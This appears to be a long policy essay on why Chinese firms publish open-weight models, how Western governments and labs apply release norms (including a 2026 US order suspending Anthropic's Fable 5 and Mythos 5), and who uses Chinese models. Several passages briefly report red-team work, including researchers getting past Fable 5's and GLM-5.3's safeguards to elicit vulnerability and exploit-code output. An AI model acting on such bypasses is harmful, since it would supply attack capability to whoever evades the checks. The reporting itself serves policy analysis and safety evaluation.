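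In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) that Alibaba claimed the model's performance rivals that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. This weakens Thompson's theory, because a company that took Xi's line as an instruction would probably not have withheld the weights of its next flagship four months later.

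The government's signals were mixed, however. Cheung and Wang note that the commerce ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Since October, developers have also had to consider Beijing's new export registration. Alibaba may still publish Qwen4-Max later.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Tencent published Hy3 in July 2026 under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence similar to MIT, and the larger Hy4 Preview in August.

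| Date | Firm and model | Access | Licence for the weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moonshot, Kimi K2 | Weights published | MIT, plus a duty on very large products to display the name | Willison |
| 2025 | Alibaba, Qwen 3 Max | Paid service only | None | Cheung and Wang |
| Early 2026 | Alibaba, strongest Qwen 3.6 | Paid service only | None | Webster |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek, V4 Pro | Weights published | MIT | ChinaTalk |
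| May 2026 | Alibaba, Qwen 3.7 Max | Weights withheld | None | Willison |
| 13–16 June 2026 | Zhipu, GLM-5.2 | Subscribers first, weights three days later | MIT | Willison |
| 6 July 2026 | Tencent, Hy3 | Weights published | Apache 2.0 | Willison |
| 16–27 July 2026 | Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Service first, weights eleven days later | Moonshot's own; most commercial hosts need an agreement | Willison |
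| July–August 2026 | Alibaba, Qwen 3.8 Max | Preview first, then weights | Alibaba seeks a revenue share from hosts | Webster |
| August 2026 | Alibaba, Qwen 3.8 27B | Weights published | Apache 2.0 | Willison |
| 14–28 August 2026 | Zhipu, GLM-5.3 | Announced first, weights two weeks later | Not MIT | Cornelißen |
| As of August 2026 | ByteDance, Doubao | Closed | None | Cheung and Wang |
| November 2026 | Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | Launched without weights | None | Bloomberg |
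| November 2026 | Zhipu, GLM-5.4 | Subscription at launch, weights promised | Not announced at launch | Willison |

### Which explanations fit

Conviction does not explain the whole industry's openness well. Yang rejected openness before he adopted it, Zhipu switched after watching DeepSeek succeed, and Alibaba has alternated between open and closed releases. Companies acting on conviction would publish their best models even when secrecy was more profitable. DeepSeek's record is consistent with that, but Liang says the company has lost nothing by being open, so its conviction has not yet been tested.

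These companies may be open because they are behind, though the evidence is mixed. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, says that Chinese companies cannot win with closed models, so they share and build on each other's work like a study group. If so, they should start closing their models as they catch up, and Alex He expects stronger incentives to protect weights if the gap narrows further. Yang's remark about laggards and Alibaba's decision to withhold the model it compares to the best American ones both support this explanation. Moonshot and ByteDance don't fit it. In October Moonshot promised the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro while claiming rough parity with leading American models, and ByteDance has kept its models closed without leading the field.

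A popular explanation for open release is that Chinese companies are short of chips because American export controls limit what they can buy. Training a model occupies chips for weeks or months, but serving it occupies them for as long as people use it, and more users need more chips. A company without enough chips to serve everyone could publish its model and let others host it. One expert told Scientific American that limited computing power makes open release more attractive but does not fully explain it.

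Kotasthane and colleagues go further and reject the chip shortage explanation. They cite reports of idle capacity at Chinese cloud providers and argue that if chips were the deciding factor, only companies with few of them would publish their models. Alibaba, which has the most chips, publishes the most models.

Their argument is weaker than it looks because it leaves out ByteDance, a large company with closed models. It also counts Alibaba's models without accounting for which ones the company publishes. Alibaba has repeatedly withheld its biggest models, which are the hardest for outsiders to run and the ones a large cloud provider is best placed to sell. Tencent is a better counterexample because it is a large company that publishes models.

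Liang's remarks also count against the shortage as the reason DeepSeek's models are open. He says demand limits the company's sales to businesses more than computing power does. DeepSeek does lack chips for training. It had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and he estimates that a model as large as the biggest American ones would need 50,000 of a newer Nvidia type or 200,000 from Huawei. The lack of training chips explains why DeepSeek's models are smaller than the largest American ones, but not why they are open.

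Cheung and Wang also suggest that publishing weights lets Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the model directly, which weakens Nvidia's hold on AI software. Liang wants this to happen, and ChinaTalk reports that he buys Huawei chips mainly to support a domestic industry. But DeepSeek could give Huawei the weights privately. Liang also describes work on a programming language that makes it easier to move software between chips, but this would be just as useful to a company with closed models. Helping chipmakers may therefore be a welcome result of openness rather than a reason for it, and the release record doesn't show which.

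Li's argument about trust has better direct support, because an executive gave it as a reason for a policy change. If it is right, companies should publish most when they need foreign customers who are suspicious of Chinese services. That fits Zhipu, but it fits Alibaba less well, since Alibaba also wants foreign customers and still withholds flagship models.

State encouragement would explain why so many companies publish. The government also has a financial stake in DeepSeek, whose backers include a national AI investment fund, according to Fortune. But Liang told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent", in the unofficial translation by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian business. ChinaTalk cautions against taking him literally, since he was probably trying to reassure investors about DeepSeek's finances. Moonshot promised K3's weights the day before Xi spoke. State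 encouragement may make openness safer and more prestigious, but companies can evidently decline, since ByteDance stayed closed after the speech.

Commercial motives fit the record best, though they lead different companies to different decisions. Publishing a model brings a little-known developer users and trust that it could not easily get otherwise, while a company with its own cloud and many customers gives up more by publishing its best model. The newer licences support this reading, because Moonshot and Alibaba now ask the hosts that benefit most to pay. So does the practice of selling a model for some days before publishing it. DeepSeek's motives are harder to determine, because conviction and self-interest would both lead it to publish until another host can run its models as cheaply as it does.

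### Safety in the companies' own words

None of these executives argues that developers should publish dangerous models. Liang criticised closed source in 2024 on the grounds that secrecy fails as a business strategy. Yang talked about customers, Li about fame and trust, and Tsai about demand for computing. According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of advanced AI never came up in Liang's four hours with investors. The omission may show a lack of concern, and it is a real difference from Western companies that give safety as a reason for withholding weights, but it is hardly evidence that Liang disputes that norm.

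In *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report on Kimi K3, the state news agency Xinhua accuses Western companies of a "closed" path that lets a few firms and nations monopolise AI. The statement it cites from Moonshot, the model's developer, covers computing efficiency and what users may do with the model, and does not criticise the West.

A senior engineer at Zhipu came closer to addressing safety in an interview with Cheung and Wang on 17 July. The engineer argued that publishing today's best Chinese models changes little for China's national security, because few people have the hardware to run them at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has enough of it, already has stronger models. This argument is less convincing for a model that needs only modest resources to find a flaw in someone's software.

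Within a month, Zhipu itself delayed GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability. In the documentation published with the weights, Zhipu says the model's hacking skills developed faster than expected, especially in the later stages of an attack. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. Zhipu's reasoning was much the same as OpenAI's when it delayed GPT-2 in 2019, although Zhipu waited two weeks instead of nine months.

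The delay may not have achieved much, since Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, bypassed the published model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Zhipu also gains commercially while it is the only seller of a new model, so its promise to make GLM-5.4 safer before publishing the weights could serve both safety and its business. Even so, Zhipu has publicly accepted that a developer should sometimes hold back a model's weights until it has made the model safer.

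## How Western governments and laboratories apply their own release norms

In April 2026, Anthropic held back a model because of its hacking skills. Zhipu later did the same, with a weaker model and for a shorter time. Chinese commentators say that such Western restraint protects an advantage as well as public safety. Either motive could produce the same decision, so who gets access is better evidence of motive than the stated reasons. Restrictions based on safety alone should depend on what a model can do and whether a user can be trusted with it, while restrictions that protect an advantage should depend on the user's country. This test is imperfect because keeping a hacking tool from a hostile army serves both purposes, but it helps when the people shut out are allies or ordinary customers.

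### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could also write code to exploit many of these flaws. Anthropic therefore gave it first to organisations that could repair important software: eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others.

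The safety reason is credible because Anthropic withheld the model from almost all American companies too, and promised its partners up to $100 million in free use. But in the same announcement, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A month later, its *2028* (2026) called for tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models, to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China.

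Anthropic presents this lead partly as a safety measure. It argues that companies in a close race would test their models less before release, and that a Chinese government with the first Mythos-level model could have used it to break into American infrastructure. It also wants democracies to set the rules for AI. The argument has critics in the West, including the newsletter ChinAI, whose *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of holding it as an article of faith. Anthropic openly wants both safety and a national advantage, so its own statements support this part of the Chinese charge.

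The early list of users for Anthropic's Claude Mythos favoured the United States and included the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model, but Germany's cybersecurity agency could only discuss it with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. In June, the European Union's cybersecurity agency became the first EU body to be offered access. A representative of a Chinese think tank also asked for access at a private meeting in Singapore, and Anthropic refused. American officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*.

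The White House was also involved in some of these decisions. In the spring, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, and the White House objected. Its reasons were security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic denied any shortage, telling Axios that "compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

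On 2 June Anthropic expanded the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it chose organisations whose failure would do the most damage, and estimates that for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists fourteen of the countries, citing the Financial Times. All fourteen are friendly to the United States, India is the only one usually counted as part of the Global South, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

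Choosing by potential damage would favour rich countries anyway, because most of the companies that maintain the world's software are there. Their repairs also protect users elsewhere, but a bank in Nairobi that wrote its own software gains nothing from them.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but it comes with classifiers, separate programs that detect certain requests and pass them to a weaker model. They cover hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. It released Mythos 5, which lacks the block on hacking, only to Glasswing partners.

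This sequence fits the safety explanation well, since Anthropic began selling the model widely once it considered the safeguards strong enough. The block on distillation is more ambiguous, because Anthropic says copies could spread without safeguards, but the block also hinders competitors. The company also still excludes people by country. Osawa, in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, describes photo identity checks that are part of its effort to keep out users in China, Russia and North Korea.

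### The June order

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required a licence before Anthropic transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located".

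The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

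Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

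Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor finding. Every weaker model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, from a series that Moonshot began publishing in 2025. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but four members of Congress, two from each party, had the same doubt. Their letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether open-weight models with the same capability remained unrestricted and whether the department had evaluated all models against one standard.

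An official gave Axios another reason for keeping the model locked, which was that the government first had to strengthen its own security systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). This is a safety argument, but it puts one state's safety first. Xi objected to that kind of reasoning in Shanghai five weeks later.

On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order to let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. He withdrew it for both models on 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his statement that a licence is "no longer required". By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the reported technique and had promised government testers earlier access to future models. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure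 Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

The legal basis was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a customer sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights, and calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as releasing the technology.

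Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part. OpenAI had already shown GPT-5.6 to officials and, on 26 June, released it first to partners the government had approved.

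The June order's effect on access is the best evidence for the Chinese charge, since the order treated a Canadian accountant and a Russian intelligence officer alike. It is less clear that officials wanted to divide users this way, which would make the charge stronger. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that Commerce may have to rely on private letters to individual companies as long as Washington has no broader AI safety rules. Because export law distinguishes people by nationality, using it to address a faulty safeguard would have discriminated against foreigners even if officials did not intend to.

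### Why the order helped the case for holding weights

A foreign company that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model over a weekend, through no fault of its own and with no one to appeal to. Lutnick could not have cut off a company running DeepSeek's weights on its own machines. Supporters of open weights could now point to an actual cut-off, whereas before June they mostly had to argue from what Washington might do.

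Cheung and Wang summarise how Chinese legal scholars make the argument. An organisation that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the model and can lose the service at any time. A closed model from its own country solves the first two problems, but the provider can still switch it off. Only having the weights removes that risk. The same reasoning would lead a Chinese ministry to distrust a closed Chinese service, so it supports more than a preference for Chinese models over American ones.

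*China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the order had "unnerved" executives, who warned that it could undercut the pitch of the Commerce Department's programme to sell American AI abroad. Xi then had a receptive audience in July, although he did not mention the order in his speech.

Open weights give users partial protection. A downloaded model will keep working, but it won't improve, and a developer or its government can withhold the next version. Users who rely on a hosting company are less secure, but they can move to another host, which Fable's customers could not do. For many organisations, the sensible response to the events of June would be to keep using the best closed service and hold an open model in reserve. That would require much less trust in China than building everything on Chinese models.

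### American policy on published weights

The June order concerned a model that Anthropic ran on servers it could switch off. The US government has no equivalent power over published weights, and until 2026 it showed little interest in acquiring one.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation covering chips and models. It required a licence to send the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world, but it exempted models whose weights were already public. The exemption made legal sense because export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can obtain. It was odd as a safety measure, however, since a developer could avoid the licence requirement by publishing the model's weights.

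The rule never took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying that it stifled American innovation. Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models but left the choice between open and closed release to the developer. It argued that American open models had strategic value because they could become global standards, and Chinese planners likewise saw free models as a way to spread influence.

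Some US officials already wanted to restrict Chinese models. During 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access without a licence, and security agencies considered a public warning. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's success revived these efforts in July 2026. People close to the White House resisted them. David Sacks, an outside adviser on AI, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. Chinese state media make a similar accusation.

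No general ban followed, and by mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) instead describes a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November officials discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) cites Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Three people familiar with the plan said it was meant to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

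A joint congressional report from the same month, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), calls open-weight distribution a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. It also finds that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete on price and performance. Its first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative".

These proposals do cite safety concerns, including the possibility that Chinese models behave in ways ordinary tests miss. But most of them depend on a model's origin, whereas a rule against dangerous releases would also apply to an American model with the same abilities. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) instead argues that every model should pass tests for cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control before it can enter the American market. Such a rule would be much easier to defend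 against a charge of protectionism. It could keep an unsafe model off American cloud services, but not off computers where people had already saved it.

### The European approach

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to a rule that applies regardless of nationality. It requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. Developers are exempt from this duty if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

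The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, whether or not they publish the weights. These duties apply equally to Mistral and to a Chinese company that puts its model on the European market. The exemption also defines "open" more narrowly than everyday usage does. Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify, because many commercial hosts need Moonshot's permission to use the model.

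The act does not forbid developers from publishing models with systemic risk, but it could still restrict some open releases if regulators interpret the duty to reduce risk strictly. If the only safeguards that work are those on the developer's own servers, as with Fable 5's classifiers, a developer would struggle to show that it had reduced the risk of a model anyone can modify. A lenient interpretation would leave the decision to publish largely with the developer.

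### Western companies that publish

Leading American companies have kept publishing models, though usually not their best. OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 were weaker than the ones it sold. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models along with much of their training data. It makes most of its money from chips, so it gains when more people run models of any kind. In July 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed worries about Chinese releases by saying that excellent open-source models "should be used", according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

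Meta has become more cautious about open release. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open-source AI was the path forward and would make the technology's benefits available to more people. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Zweifel-Keegan cites the company as an example of a broader American retreat from openness, which he attributes to commercial consolidation and anxiety about national security.

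As in China, Western companies that profit from wide use therefore disagree about release norms with those that profit from selling access, so it is hard to describe China's releases as an attack on a Western consensus.

### Access through services

Defenders of closed models answer the charge of unfairness by arguing that people can get most of a model's benefits without its weights. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 supports this argument. The company sold one of the strongest models in the world to customers in many countries within days of finishing its safeguards, and its early data showed that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions. If Anthropic had published the weights, users could have removed the safeguards and the company could no longer have monitored use. In October Anthropic also opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply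 for versions with fewer restrictions.

This answers the complaint that closed release leaves poor countries with nothing, if the price is low enough. Governments or development banks could pay for access, as they do for medicines. Anthropic writes that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities for defence, so by its own reasoning its programme should be much wider than it was in June.

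It does not resolve the complaint about power, since the provider and its government still control the service. A hospital in Ghana would need some assurance of continued service, such as a treaty or contract limiting when the US government may interrupt it. The transparent statutory process that Anthropic has called for would help, but American law would still govern foreign users, who have no vote in the United States.

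### How settled the norm is

Western actors showed some agreement in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI each limited who could first use a powerful model, the Commerce Department acted on the view that some capabilities should not spread freely, and European law places extra duties on the riskiest models. All of them accept that a sufficiently dangerous model should not go to everyone without safeguards.

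Western governments and laboratories have not agreed on how to apply their own release norm. Anthropic judged Fable 5 safe enough to sell, and three days later the US government disagreed. The United States has licensed access to a closed model but left published weights unrestricted, and officials in the same administration have both promoted open models and tried to ban foreign ones. Chinese officials or developers who wanted to comply with the norm would therefore have trouble determining what it requires.

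Allied governments are not much better placed. Britain could not insist on testing models before release, because its AI Security Institute relies on companies to volunteer them. The institute tested Mythos Preview in April, but Anthropic reportedly released Mythos 5.1 in September without giving it a chance to test the model first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that this may have been a single decision rather than a policy.

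## Who uses Chinese open-weight models and what they gain

People can download Qwen without permission from Anthropic or the US Commerce Department. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, recorded more than two billion downloads of Qwen models between January and August 2026. If the Chinese argument from fairness is right, some of the benefit should be reaching countries that had no access to Mythos. Download figures are poor evidence of whether it is, because they mostly show whose models people download, and rarely where those people live or what they do with the models.

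### What the download figures count

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models using Hugging Face's download counts. Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models. Qwen alone had 942 million, about twice as many as Meta's Llama.

Newer figures are higher and less consistent. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models since January, while Alibaba announced more than 3 billion (TNW, *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*). Alibaba's total includes other platforms, such as China's ModelScope, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) from CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body. Qwen leads on either count. Hugging Face recorded 418 million downloads for Google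 and 227 million for Meta (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*).

Another common measure is the number of derivatives, modified versions of a model that people upload for others. In March 2026, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, put Qwen's derivatives at over 100,000. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of 151,448 by August, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Alibaba claims over 300,000. It may be counting more loosely, since Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* found 113,000 models that used Qwen as a base in mid-2025, but over 200,000 that carried a Qwen tag. Most uploads attract little interest. theCUBE Research reports that about 86% of public models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total.

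Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, whether a person or a program makes it. A software company whose automated tests fetch a small model 50 times a day would add over 18,000 downloads a year without any users. A health ministry that downloads a model once and runs it for every clinic in the country would add only one. Lambert and Brand warn of both distortions, but find that other measures of usage show the same trend.

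Repeated automated downloads inflate the download figures for small models most, and three-quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen 3 models had as many downloads as all the models of Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. American developers do better when Lambert and Brand compare models of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the baseline number of downloads for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM 4.7 fell below their baselines.

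The biggest problem for the argument about poor countries is that these statistics classify downloads by the developer's country, not the user's. A download of Qwen counts towards China's lead whether it happens in Shenzhen or Nairobi.

### Traffic and scientific papers

OpenRouter, an online marketplace where programmers can send requests to hundreds of competing models, records how many tokens (fragments of words) each model processes. Among the ten most used open models, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026, according to Lambert and Brand's data. When closed models are included, Chinese developers' models processed just under half of all tokens in the week of 3–9 August 2026 (34.25 trillion of 69 trillion), according to Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally*.

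OpenRouter's traffic is better evidence of use than downloads are, but it covers only that marketplace's customers and excludes purchases made directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Dataconomy reports that programming makes up over half of OpenRouter's tokens and that free promotions raised the volume for MiniMax's M2.5. People who use a Chinese model through its developer's servers get none of the control that comes with holding the weights.

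Scientific papers give some evidence of where users work. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and identified 157,446, published between January 2023 and June 2026, whose authors had used a language model in their research. A program first searched for model names. Classifiers then removed false matches ("solar" rarely means the SOLAR model), papers that only mentioned a model, and statements that AI had helped with the writing. Dunivin trained the classifiers on passages labelled by a DeepSeek model, after checking its labels on 150 hand-coded passages. The classifier that separated use from mention agreed with the DeepSeek labels 89% of the time.

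About 40% of the papers used only one family of models. These are the most informative because the researchers had to choose a family, whereas researchers comparing models include as many as they can. In the first half of 2026, 44% of single-family papers used an open-weight family, and half of those used Qwen. The share using OpenAI's GPT models was also 44%, down from 81% in 2023.

Dunivin compares China only with the rest of the world, not with individual countries. After adjusting for date and field, a single-family paper with a first or last author at a Chinese institution had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model in 2026. For papers with no visible link to China, the chance was 9.2%, up from 0.3% in 2023. Researchers at Chinese institutions were slightly less likely than others to use non-Chinese open models, so a general preference for openness can't explain the gap.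 These estimates are uncertain because Dunivin could find the authors' country for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen.

Scientists outside China have taken up Chinese models, but much less than you would expect from the download figures. Dunivin's data include no separate result for Africa, Latin America or any poor country.

### Public use in Singapore and beyond

Singapore is the best-documented case of a government building on a Chinese model. Its national programme, AI Singapore, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025) describes the project as part of a S$70 million national programme. Tan, a senior minister of state, said that SEA-LION is "not a frontier model" and that its value lies in understanding the region. In November 2025 AI Singapore switched from Meta's models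 to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. TechNode (2025) reports that the new version was trained on another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. Alibaba Cloud provided technical support, while AI Singapore supplied regional data and evaluated the model.

AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* (May 2026) describes how developers started from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it further in Burmese, Indonesian, Filipino, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. They also trained it to copy the probabilities that a Qwen model almost fifteen times as large gave to each possible next token. Paid services rarely reveal those probabilities in full, so this method usually requires the larger model's weights. AI Singapore then published its own model under the MIT licence, with a warning that it had not aligned the model for safety. The team used OpenAI's gpt-oss to judge the model's conversations,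 so the project relied on American open weights as well as Chinese ones.

Free access to the resulting model matters more to Singapore's neighbours than to Singapore, which is rich and could have paid for a closed service. Many speakers of these languages live in much poorer countries. Over 200 teams from the region registered for a contest to build applications with models such as SEA-LION.

The evidence for Africa and Latin America is much thinner. Rai reports that Alibaba distributes Qwen to businesses in Africa through its cloud. In *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Gardels quotes Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and former chief scientist at Baidu, as saying that African countries use DeepSeek and a few other Chinese models "far more than American models", but Ng gave no figures. Cheung and Wang say uptake in both regions is quick but don't describe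 any country's experience. All of these people may be right, since low prices matter most where budgets are small. But none of them identifies a ministry, school system or hospital that has benefited from the models, which is the kind of evidence needed to support China's claim to be helping poor countries.

### What it takes to run a model

Few organisations can run the largest open models, such as Kimi K3, themselves. To answer questions at a useful speed, a computer needs to hold all of a model's weights in the memory of specialised chips called accelerators. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each. A common type of accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 18 of them (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5). At 8 bits each, the weights would fill 2.8 terabytes and need 35 accelerators.

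Moonshot already stores most of the model's weights at 4 bits each, so users cannot halve the memory requirement again without losing quality. Some parts need greater precision, which brings the file to 1.56 terabytes, enough to require 20 accelerators. Keeping track of each conversation takes additional memory.

K3's design reduces calculation but hardly changes the memory requirement. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that 104 billion parameters are active at any moment, because the model sends each token through only 16 of its 896 "experts", or specialised sub-networks. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded. The chipmaker AMD (2026) fitted K3 onto a single server, but that server held eight AMD accelerators with 288 gibibytes of memory each.

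Small models need far less hardware. AI Singapore's 27-billion-parameter model uses about 55 gigabytes of memory and runs on one 80-gigabyte accelerator. Alibaba Cloud says the earlier 32-billion-parameter version can run on a consumer laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. An 8-billion-parameter model, a size AI Singapore also offers, needs only about 4 gigabytes for its weights at 4 bits. A district hospital could run a model of that size on site, without sending patients' records anywhere. It would be much less capable than K3 but good enough for some translation and paperwork.

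Small models under permissive licences are therefore the most useful open models for a poor country. Such licences are also common. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* reports Hugging Face's finding that 81% of the 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters released in 2026 used the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, although some recent large ones have stricter terms.

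Very large open models help such a country mainly in two indirect ways. Regional laboratories can use them as teachers, as AI Singapore did, and competing hosts can offer them as a service. Users of a hosted model buy access much as they would from OpenAI, so they gain only if the price is lower or they can change hosts. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for GPT-5.5, and Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by OpenRouter's analysts that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than leading American ones. But the best open models are not always this cheap. Moonshot's K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that Moonshot did not price it as a discount substitute.

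Most organisations in poor countries could not have run Qwen4-Max, so Alibaba's decision to withhold its weights does them little direct harm. They would lose more if Alibaba stopped publishing its small models, or the larger models that laboratories use to improve the small ones.

### Capacity and dependence

Officials in recipient countries have practical reasons to want a model whose weights they can keep. Policy Circle's *China’s AI strategy is built for the world beyond America*, an Indian analysis, mentions ministries that handle tax or medical records and businesses in Indonesia, Brazil or Kenya that work in local languages. It adds that Western arguments about safety can sound like an attempt to preserve a technological hierarchy. Ng thinks the American order that cut off access to Fable 5 in June made many governments more anxious to secure their own supply of AI.

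A country's ability to use the weights depends on its computing power and skilled workers. Policy Circle expects India, which has a large software workforce, to keep relying on imported chips, foreign clouds and adapted foreign models unless the government invests in computing and research. Tan stressed the shortage of people who understand both AI and the field where it is used, such as accounting or health care. China has offered 5,000 training places over five years, an average of 1,000 a year for the entire developing world.

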